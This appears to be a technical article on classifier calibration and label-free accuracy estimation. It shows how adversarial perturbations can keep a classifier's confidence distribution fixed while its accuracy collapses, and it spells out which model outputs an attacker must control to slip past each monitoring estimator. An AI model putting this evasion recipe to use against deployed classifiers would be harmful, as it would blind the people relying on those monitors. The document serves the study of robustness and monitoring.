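# Adversarial inputs that change a classifier's accuracy while its confidence distribution stays the same

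## What a classifier's confidence means and how it is checked

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or scans into healthy and diseased. Most current classifiers are neural networks that give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, commonly read as the probability that the answer is right. Engineers use confidence to decide which answers to trust and to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. Both uses assume a stable relationship between confidence and correctness. An attacker can change this relationship by making small changes to the inputs, while leaving the overall distribution of confidences as it was. Accuracy may then be quite different, or it may be the same but with the errors among the most confident answers.

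### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural network produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox gives a picture the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest of these values, 0.67, also called the maximum softmax probability.

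This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a classifier with a confidence of 0.67 is right 67% of the time. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Checking whether confidence tracks correctness requires labels, as does measuring accuracy, the share of inputs on which the classifier's answer matches the true label. The classifier produces a confidence with every prediction, whether or not the input is labeled.

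### Calibration, its measures and its repair

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 should be right. That proportion depends on the source of the inputs and labels, so calibration is a property of a classifier and a data source together. The same network can be calibrated on one hospital's scans and badly miscalibrated on another's.

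With finitely many predictions, almost no two share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the accuracy and the average confidence within each bin $B_m$ and weights the gaps by the number of predictions there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Few of an accurate classifier's predictions fall in the low bins, which is one reason that *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) favors bins holding equal numbers of predictions. With either method, overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out, so some miscalibration can go unmeasured. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that binning tends to make ECE too low, and reports the Brier score alongside it.

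The Brier score needs no bins. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasting. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, use a version that looks only at the top class:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (c_n - p_n)^2,$$

where $p_n$ is the confidence of prediction $n$, and $c_n$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at confidence 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. The score mixes calibration with how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so a bad value does not tell anyone which of the two is at fault.

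Temperature scaling, the usual repair for poor calibration, divides all logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. In the example above, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.67 to 0.51, and $T = 0.62$ raises it to 0.81. The highest-scoring class stays the same for every positive $T$, so accuracy cannot change. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the true classes the highest likelihood on a validation set of labelled data held back from training. Adjusting this one parameter is often enough. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%.

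The network in that experiment was overconfident, as was typical in 2017. Newer image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, a recent architecture, on the ImageNet benchmark, because its confidence was lower than its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports the same pattern for classifiers of brain tumour scans. The average fitted temperature was 0.62, and ECE fell from about 0.07 to about 0.02.

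All of this assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the validation data and the data the classifier later receives come from the same distribution. Hekler and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using pictures degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions at five levels of severity. These corruptions weren't designed to defeat temperature scaling, but at the two highest levels it still made calibration worse for a model called EVA, raising the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with the unscaled model.

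### Averages, levels and ranking

A classifier's confidence can agree with its correctness in three ways. The first is agreement on average, where the mean confidence over a set of inputs equals the accuracy on that set. The second is calibration, which is stricter because it requires agreement at every level of confidence, and so implies agreement on average. The third is ranking, where right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, whether or not the confidence values match the accuracy.

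The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100. The wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%, which would give little reason to doubt one seen alone, but they generally had lower confidence than the right answers.

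The three can differ. For example, if a classifier makes 50 predictions at confidence 0.9 and 50 at 0.6, its mean confidence is 0.75. The table shows three of the many ways the correct predictions could be split between the two groups.

| Case | Right at confidence 0.9 | Right at confidence 0.6 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
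| B | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| C | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 30% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.375 |

Case A is calibrated. In case B, average confidence still equals accuracy, but the classifier is no longer calibrated, and its AUROC is below 0.5 because its more confident answers are less often correct. In case C, accuracy is only 30% and confidence doesn't match accuracy on average or at either confidence level, but the AUROC is slightly higher than in case A.

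A classifier can also be calibrated even if its confidence does not rank right answers above wrong ones. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that always outputs the base rate. If all 100 predictions had confidence 0.75 and 75 were right, the ECE would be 0 and the AUROC 0.5. The Brier score would be 0.188, worse than in case A, because it penalises the failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. The ECE does not measure that failure. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out this limitation in cervical screening.

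Temperature scaling does little to improve how a classifier ranks inputs by confidence. With two classes, the order stays exactly the same. With three or more, two inputs can swap places because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, but the method is not designed to improve the order. On ordinary data, the order is usually decent before scaling. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted an ImageNet model's predictions into 15 bins by confidence and found that accuracy rose from each bin to the next.

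### The confidence distribution and the joint distribution

Cases A, B and C have the same confidence distribution, with half the predictions at 0.9 and half at 0.6. They differ in the joint distribution of confidence and correctness, which is how often each confidence occurs with a right answer and how often with a wrong one.

The distinction comes from weather forecasting. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, based the evaluation of forecasts on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, and studied ways of splitting it into factors. One of these, the calibration-refinement factorization, reads as follows for a classifier:

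$$P(\text{correct},\, p) = P(\text{correct} \mid p) \times P(p).$$

The factor $P(p)$ is the confidence distribution. Anyone who can run the classifier can draw it as a histogram. The factor $P(\text{correct} \mid p)$ is the accuracy at each level of confidence, and nobody can measure it without labels. Accuracy needs both:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{p} P(\text{correct} \mid p)\, P(p).$$

In case A this is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and in case C, with the same histogram, it is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.30$.

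For a calibrated classifier, $P(\text{correct} \mid p) = p$, so accuracy equals mean confidence. Mean confidence can therefore be used to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. This estimate takes the confidence histogram from the new inputs but the calibration curve from old labelled data, so it is right only if the same curve holds for the new inputs.

The confidence distribution and the ECE together do not always determine the accuracy. Emde and colleagues describe a two-class data set on which every prediction is right and has confidence 0.5, so the accuracy is 1 and the ECE is 0.5. Flipping all the labels leaves the confidences and the ECE unchanged but lowers the accuracy to 0.

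### Adversarial examples

Data can stop matching an old calibration curve through accidental drift or because an attacker deliberately alters it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Building such inputs for a model already in use is called an evasion attack. The same techniques can also produce inputs that change the model's confidence without changing its prediction.

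The perturbation budget defines which inputs count as "similar". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) specifies a set of allowed perturbations around each input. For images, the limit is usually that each pixel value may change by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. On the common scale of 256 brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 levels, a change people often cannot see.

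Attackers commonly use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a good perturbation within the budget. The attacker starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has gone over the limit back within it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran this from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that attackers relying on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark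 attack. The attacker can also replace the loss with any other quantity that varies smoothly with the classifier's outputs, including one that is highest when the classifier reports a chosen confidence.

Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none and can at most send inputs and read the outputs, which according to NIST may be only labels or may include confidences. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the trained parameters. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. Transfer attacks are somewhat weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it kept an accuracy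 of 46% against their strongest white-box attacker and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

Classifiers also tend to be poorly calibrated on the inputs that are easiest to attack. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Qin, Wang and colleagues sorted clean test images into ten groups by how large a perturbation it took to change the prediction. Predictions were generally most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack, while ECE was close to 0 on the hardest. On ImageNet, however, the very easiest group was fairly well calibrated. A low ECE over a whole test set can therefore hide a minority of easily attacked inputs on which confidence was less reliable even before any attack.

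### Two uses that depend on the link

A confidence gate is a rule that accepts answers above a confidence threshold and defers the rest to a person or another system. For example, Guo and colleagues wrote that a diagnostic network should hand over to human doctors when its confidence is low. Hao and colleagues use a gate to save computation. A small model answers first, and a larger model runs only if the small model's confidence is too low. They calibrate the models beforehand, and temperature scaling reduced their ImageNet model's ECE on held-out test data from 0.262 to 0.030.

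A gate with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would accept 50 answers and defer 50 in every case in the table. In case A, 45 of the accepted answers are right. In case B, only 30 are, and the gate defers the more accurate half for review. Overall accuracy is 75% in both cases, so measuring it against labels would not reveal the problem.

The other use is the label-free accuracy estimate, which estimates accuracy on new data without that data's labels. The simplest is the mean confidence of a calibrated classifier, and researchers keep developing more complex ones. For example, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) rescales the outputs of a large general-purpose model until their distribution on the unlabelled test data resembles that of the model under evaluation. For all three cases in the table, mean confidence gives an estimate of 75%, which is exactly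 right for A and B but 45 percentage points too high for C.

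## Estimating accuracy from confidence when there are no labels

A hospital that adopts an X-ray classifier needs to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own patients. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use this example to explain that engineers want to estimate accuracy without labels because labelling new images every time the data change can cost too much. For radar at sea, labels may be unavailable when they are needed, because nobody knows in advance which ships will pass or where. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, want an estimate so that operators can tell when a detector needs retraining, since needless retraining costs money and can introduce errors.

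The estimators below start from a trained classifier, a labelled validation set of clean data and a set of new inputs without labels.

### Three estimators

The simplest, average confidence, is the mean-confidence estimate introduced above, written here for $n$ new inputs with confidences $p_i$:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, estimates accuracy separately for each predicted class by averaging the confidence of the predictions in that class. Like the overall average, these estimates require confidences that are calibrated on the new data.

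Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which allows for a classifier that is already miscalibrated on clean data. It measures how far the mean confidence $\bar p$ has fallen and, in its simplest form, assumes that accuracy has fallen by the same amount:

$$\text{DoC} = \bar p_{\text{val}} - \bar p_{\text{new}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{DoC}} = \text{acc}_{\text{val}} - \text{DoC}.$$

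Their main version replaces this one-for-one rule with a linear regression that predicts the loss of accuracy from the DoC. They fitted it to labeled data sets that had shifted in known ways.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It counts confident predictions instead of averaging. Engineers first choose a threshold $t$ on the $m$ validation inputs so that the share of confidences below it equals the error rate:

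$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[p_j < t] = 1 - \text{acc}_{\text{val}}.$$

They then keep $t$ fixed and take the share of new inputs at or above it as the accuracy:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{ATC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[p_i \ge t].$$

Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy in place of the top probability. This score uses the whole probability vector, and it is high when nearly all the probability is on one class and low when the probability is spread out.

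The table shows a small example, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Data | Confidences | Mean | At or above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, 8 of 10 right | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.86 | 8 |
| New, labels unknown | 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.75, 0.68, 0.62, 0.57, 0.45 | 0.76 | 6 |

Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 76%. DoC without regression gives 70%, because mean confidence has fallen by 0.10, and ATC gives 60%. We would need the labels to know which estimate is closest to the true accuracy.

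The threshold is fitted using only the number of validation errors, not their confidences. It would be the same whether the two wrong answers had confidences of 0.65 and 0.55 or 0.99 and 0.98. If the new inputs had exactly the same ten confidences as the validation set, DoC and ATC would both estimate 80% accuracy and average confidence would give 86%, whatever the true accuracy.

### Results on ordinary shifts

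Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet networks on natural shifts, which come from how people collected the pictures. The test sets included newly gathered photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave a mean absolute error (the average distance between estimated and true accuracy) of 0.23. Average confidence reduced this to 0.092, DoC without regression to 0.072, and DoC with regression to about 0.050, or 5 percentage points. They had fitted the regression only on synthetic corruptions, so it carried over to a different kind of shift. The regression did worse for networks whose training had included synthetic corruptions.

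A year later, Garg and colleagues reported that ATC was 2 to 4 times more accurate than earlier methods. On natural ImageNet shifts, after temperature scaling, the entropy version was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence and 5.8 for DoC without regression. ATC was much less accurate when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of a known class, such as breeds missing from the training set. On Living-17, a benchmark that tests this, its error rose from about 4 points on familiar subtypes to between 11 and 14 on new ones, where the other methods' errors exceeded 23 points.

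ATC's lead was smaller in later comparisons. Across the 18 settings in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, the average error was 8.5 points for ATC, 12.3 for average confidence and 12.7 for DoC. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. It tested how well each estimator ranked the models, and counted a rank correlation above 0.7 as effective (1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one). Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10 pictures with synthetic corruptions, the kind of test that earlier papers had used most, but only one was effective on chest X-rays from a subgroup of patients. On those X-rays, ATC's correlation was 0.05 and DoC's was −0.75, so DoC tended to rank worse models above better ones.

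Yu and colleagues suggest that the cause is overconfidence on particular subgroups. In a data set of faces, for example, most blond people in the training pictures are women, and the networks learn to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Confidence can therefore stay high on wrong answers even when there is no attacker.

### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered natural photographs that its collectors chose because a strong classifier of the time got them wrong. Guillory and colleagues' networks were on average 0.87 less accurate on these pictures than on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Accuracy estimates based on average confidence were off by 0.476, and those based on DoC by 0.389. Fitting DoC's regression on natural shifts instead of synthetic ones reduced its error to 0.293, which is still almost six times its error on the ordinary natural shifts.

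A fall of 0.87 means that the networks' average accuracy on ImageNet-A was at most 0.13. The average-confidence estimate was therefore at most about 0.61, well below their accuracy of at least 0.87 on the ordinary photographs. So confidence did fall on the difficult pictures, but far less than accuracy did. The collectors selected for wrong answers but did not try to keep confidence at its usual level, which an attacker could do.

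Newer studies differ on how well these estimators rank models on ImageNet-A. Yu and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.50 for ATC and 0.21 for DoC. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, found 0.83 for ATC and 0.88 for DoC with a different, larger pool of models. Even the higher correlations would not make the accuracy estimates safe to use, because an estimator that overestimates every model's accuracy by 40 points can still rank the models perfectly.

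### Estimators that read more than the top probability

Most of the strongest recent estimators use the whole probability vector. One approach checks whether the classifier still predicts the classes in the expected proportions. Zang and colleagues' version, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), pairs each output with a class label, with the labels in the same proportions as in the clean data. Each pair's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that class. POT finds the pairing with the lowest average score and uses that average as the estimated error rate. Without the constraint on proportions, each output would be paired with its top class, and the estimated accuracy would equal the average confidence. The constraint can only raise the average score, so POT's accuracy estimate never exceeds average confidence.

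Suppose that half of all radar echoes come from targets and half from clutter such as waves, and that a failing detector always answers "clutter" with confidence 0.99. Its accuracy is 50%, but average confidence gives an estimate of 99%. POT must pair half of the outputs with "target", at a transport cost of 0.99 each, and correctly estimates 50%.

Zang and colleagues tested POT on 71 radar recordings made over several days and in different sea conditions. They trained each detector on one recording and applied it to the other 70. Their error measure gives equal weight to each band of true error rates, so that easy recordings do not dominate. By this measure, estimates from average confidence were off by 32.2 percentage points, DoC by 31.5 and ATC by 27.1. POT was off by 3.8 points, and TPOT, a variant with an ATC-style threshold, by 2.2.

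This accuracy depends on the class proportions staying the same. If the detector mistook as many targets for clutter as clutter echoes for targets, all at confidence 0.99, the proportions would look normal and POT would estimate an accuracy of 99%. Changed proportions can also mislead this kind of estimator. Yu and colleagues tested an earlier one, confidence optimal transport (COT), on pictures of waterbirds only, although the validation data also included landbirds. COT rated the best models lowest, with a rank correlation of −0.96, because a model that correctly answered "waterbird" every time was the furthest from the expected proportions.

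The nuclear norm also combines confidence with the spread of predictions over the classes. Deng and colleagues stack the probability vectors of all new inputs into a matrix and add up its singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends in each independent direction. After scaling, the score is 1 for a two-class classifier that is certain of every answer and uses both classes equally. It is 0.71 if the classifier is certain but always picks the same class, and 0.5 if it always gives both classes a probability of 0.5. When they tested fixed models on many test sets, a linear fit on this score explained 98% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 89% for ATC and 86% for average confidence. The score became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many examples as the most common one. It is also worse at comparing different models. On ImageNet-A, Yu and colleagues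 measured a rank correlation of only 0.14.

Other methods use the logits. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so energy can differ between inputs that the estimators above cannot distinguish. In Deng and colleagues' tests, however, energy explained 80% of the variation in accuracy, less than average confidence did. *MANO* (Xie and Odonnat, 2024) normalises the logits before summarising them, because overconfidence affects methods based on raw logits, especially under natural shifts. *ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy from anchor points in logit space.

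*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the logits, but uses them to improve the older estimators. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. The paper's tool, MOVAL, therefore fits a separate temperature, correction or threshold for each predicted class. Across three classification tasks with 197 shifts, this reduced ATC's error from 4.4 to 3.5 points, or from 4.5 to 2.9 when ATC was combined with temperature scaling. MOVAL can also average several confidence scores, including entropy and energy.

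FRAP, the method proposed in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, blends the rescaled outputs of a general-purpose image model with the classifier's own, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. It then measures how well the classifier's probability vector agrees with the blend and applies a threshold fitted on validation data, as in ATC. Its average error over the 18 settings was 6.5 points with CLIP as the image model and 7.3 with SigLIP, compared with 6.7 for the thresholded version of COT, which uses no second model. Replacing the second model's outputs with random ones raised the error only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's, so much of FRAP's estimate seems to come from the classifier under evaluation.

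Some estimators use more than the classifier's outputs for the new inputs. The dispersion score in Yu and colleagues' benchmark measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's features, the internal values from which the last layer computes the logits. Projection Norm compares the parameters of retrained networks, and *ODD* (2025) trains a second model to disagree with the first.

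### What each estimator reads and assumes

Each method takes something from the new data and assumes that something else still holds from the clean data.

| Estimator | Reads from the new data | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Top probability | The classifier is calibrated on the new data |
| DoC | Top probability | Accuracy falls with mean confidence, one for one or along the fitted line |
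| ATC | Top probability, or whole vector in the entropy version | The share of scores below the threshold still equals the error rate |
| MOVAL | Logits and predicted class | The fitted corrections still hold within each predicted class |
| POT, TPOT, COT | Whole probability vector | Class proportions are unchanged |
| Nuclear norm | Whole probability vectors of all inputs together | Classes are fairly balanced, and the score still tracks accuracy |
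| MaNo, the method of Xie and Odonnat | Logits | Boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs |
| FRAP | Whole probability vector and a second model's outputs | The classes and their relation to the inputs are unchanged |
| Dispersion score | Features | Well-separated predicted classes still mean high accuracy |

Many papers describe their assumption more generally as covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this the common assumption of performance estimation. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that if the relation between inputs and labels changes, a model may stay confident in answers that have become wrong.

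Average confidence can misestimate accuracy even when the only change is covariate shift. For example, a classifier may be calibrated overall because its overconfidence on night-time photographs cancels its underconfidence on daytime ones. A larger share of night-time photographs would then make the estimate too high, although no photograph's correct label has changed. Adversarial examples are a more extreme case, because the perturbation preserves the true label but can completely change how often confident answers are right. They may also fall outside Garg and colleagues' definition of covariate shift, which requires new inputs to come from regions that the clean data cover. Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator can work for every kind of shift.

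An attacker has to control whichever model outputs the estimator uses. Average confidence, DoC and the standard version of ATC stay the same if the distribution of top probabilities matches the one on clean data. To leave POT unchanged as well, the attacker must preserve the class proportions and how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. For Energy, the attacker must also control the overall level of the logits. For FRAP, the same perturbed images must produce suitable outputs from a second model that the attacker may not have access to.

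## Why one confidence distribution is compatible with any accuracy

Matching the clean confidence distribution leaves average confidence, DoC and the standard version of ATC unchanged, whatever happens to accuracy. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The estimate depends on the new data only through their confidence distribution. Everything else in it, such as ATC's threshold, comes from clean data.
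2. The attacked data have the same confidence distribution as the clean data.
3. Accuracy is the average of $P(\text{correct} \mid p)$ over the confidence distribution, which does not determine $P(\text{correct} \mid p)$.

The first two premises imply that the estimate is the same number $\hat a$ on both data sets. The third allows the clean accuracy $A$ and the attacked accuracy $A'$ to differ, and then

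$$|\hat a - A| + |\hat a - A'| \ge |A - A'|.$$

An estimator that is exactly right on clean data is therefore wrong on attacked data by the full difference in accuracy. Choosing an estimate between the two accuracies doesn't help much. If accuracy falls from 90% to 18%, an estimate of 54% is off by 36 points in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them.

The premises don't limit how far apart $A$ and $A'$ can be, because the fraction of correct answers at each confidence level can be anything from 0 to 1. If that fraction is 0.3 at every level, accuracy is 30% whatever the confidence distribution is.

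Suppose a monitoring program reads only confidences and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean batches. If an attack leaves the confidence distribution unchanged, the program will also raise an alarm on 5% of attacked batches drawn in the same way, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

In practice the two confidence distributions may match only approximately. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of values. Average confidence, DoC without regression and ATC can then move by at most $\delta$, so a distance of 0.01 shifts the estimates by at most one percentage point. An alarm can be more sensitive because small mismatches add up over a batch. With $n$ independent inputs, the probability that it goes off can rise by up to $n\delta$. A large batch might therefore expose an attacker who matched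 the distributions carelessly, though the alarm would only show that the confidences had changed and wouldn't reveal the accuracy.

### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 800 images a confidence of 0.95, 100 a confidence of 0.85 and 100 a confidence of 0.55. Accuracy and mean confidence are both 90%. In each group, an attacker changes 80% of the correct predictions and 80% of the incorrect ones, always to a wrong class, and leaves every image's confidence as it was. This requires at least three classes, because with only two, changing a wrong prediction makes it right.

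| Confidence | Images | Right before | Right after | Accuracy after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 760 | 152 | 19% | 0.76 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 85 | 17 | 17% | 0.68 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 11 | 11% | 0.44 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 18% | 0.72 |

Accuracy is now 18%, but average confidence still gives an estimate of 90%. The difference of confidences is 0, so the DoC estimate also shows no drop in accuracy. ATC's threshold is set so that 100 of the clean confidences are below it, which puts it above 0.55 and no higher than 0.85. Exactly 100 of the attacked confidences are also below it, so the estimated error rate stays at 10%.

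Labels would reveal the damage. The ECE has risen from 0 to

$$0.8 \times 0.76 + 0.1 \times 0.68 + 0.1 \times 0.44 = 0.72,$$

and the AUROC has fallen from 0.74 to 0.53, close to chance. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the same 900 images as before, but only 169 of those answers are right, down from 845.

The attacker can reach any accuracy from 0 to 90% by choosing what share of the predictions to change. An attack that keeps accuracy at 90% can also do harm. Suppose the attacker makes 60 more answers wrong at confidence 0.95 and corrects all 60 errors at the two lower levels. Then 700 of the 800 most confident answers are right, as are all 200 others. The label-free estimates are correct, but the AUROC is 0.39 and the ECE is 0.12. The gate accepts 100 wrong answers instead of 55, and every answer it defers is right.

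### A lower bound on the calibration error

Recalibrating the classifier on clean data does not prevent any of this. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, propose a form of temperature scaling that makes mean confidence equal accuracy on the validation set. They choose the temperature $T$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k\, \text{softmax}(z_i/T)_k = \text{acc}_{\text{val}}.$$

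Mean confidence falls steadily as $T$ rises, so only one temperature fits, and a simple search finds it. The results are close to those of ordinary temperature scaling. For one CIFAR-10 network, the new rule gave $T = 1.86$ and reduced the ECE from 7.9% to 2.5%, while the usual rule gave $T = 1.78$ and an ECE of 3.0%.

Suppose that such a recalibration sets mean confidence to the clean accuracy $A$, and that the recalibrated confidences have the same distribution on attacked data, where accuracy is $A'$. Then

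$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|p - P(\text{correct}\mid p)\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[p] - A'\bigr| = |A - A'|.$$

The inequality holds because gaps of opposite sign cancel on the right-hand side but not on the left. When every gap has the same sign, as in the table above, the ECE equals the bound. In the variant where accuracy stayed at 90%, the bound is 0 and the ECE is 0.12.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove an equivalent inequality. They define overconfidence $o$ as the mean confidence of wrong answers, and underconfidence $u$ as the mean of $1-p$ over right answers, and show that

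$$\bigl|\,o\,P(\text{wrong}) - u\,P(\text{right})\,\bigr| \le \text{ECE}.$$

The left-hand side is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. After the attack in the table, mean confidence is 0.735 and accuracy is 0.015, so the difference is again 0.72. The theorem also covers versions of the ECE that give more weight to large gaps.

On labelled attacked data, the measured ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, whatever bins are used. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning can only lower the calibration error. A single bin containing every prediction still gives that difference, and splitting the bin can't reduce it. Binning can hide other miscalibration, however. For any choice of bins, they construct data on which the binned error is 0 although the true error is at least 0.49. In their ImageNet experiment,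 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that. An attacker could therefore rearrange errors within bins without changing the measured ECE, as long as each bin's accuracy stays equal to its mean confidence.

The bound assumes that the recalibrated confidences match. They do if the recalibration depends only on the top probability, as with a lookup table that replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured at that level. Temperature scaling uses all the logits, so it can map equal confidences to different values. For example, the predictions (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) have the same confidence, but $T = 2$ changes it to 0.52 for the first and 0.46 for the second. With three or more classes, an attacker who matches only the raw confidences may therefore shift the rescaled ones, and the ECE is then at least the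 difference between their new mean and $A'$. To keep the bound at $|A - A'|$, the attacker can match the rescaled confidences or preserve the other probabilities as well.

### What unlabelled inputs leave open

An engineer could look at the new images as well as their confidences. Garg and colleagues consider an observer with unlimited data, who knows exactly the joint distribution of clean inputs and labels and the distribution of new inputs. The observer lacks only the new labelling rule, the probability $P(y \mid x)$ of each label $y$ for a given input $x$.

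Accuracy is identifiable when the observer's knowledge allows only one value for it. By their Proposition 1, without further assumptions, the accuracy of arbitrary classifiers is identifiable if and only if that knowledge allows only one labelling rule. An observer who knows the inputs and the rule can calculate any classifier's accuracy. Conversely, suppose that two different rules for classes 0 and 1 are both possible. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first rule gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever it gives class 1 a lower probability. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first rule than under the second. Since the observer sees the same data under either rule, no estimate of the accuracy can be right for both.

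The proof chooses the classifier to suit the two rules, so it does not show that every classifier's accuracy is unknowable when the labelling rule is uncertain. For example, if the rules differ only in whether they label certain pictures as dogs or foxes, a classifier that labels all those pictures as cats has zero accuracy on them under either rule.

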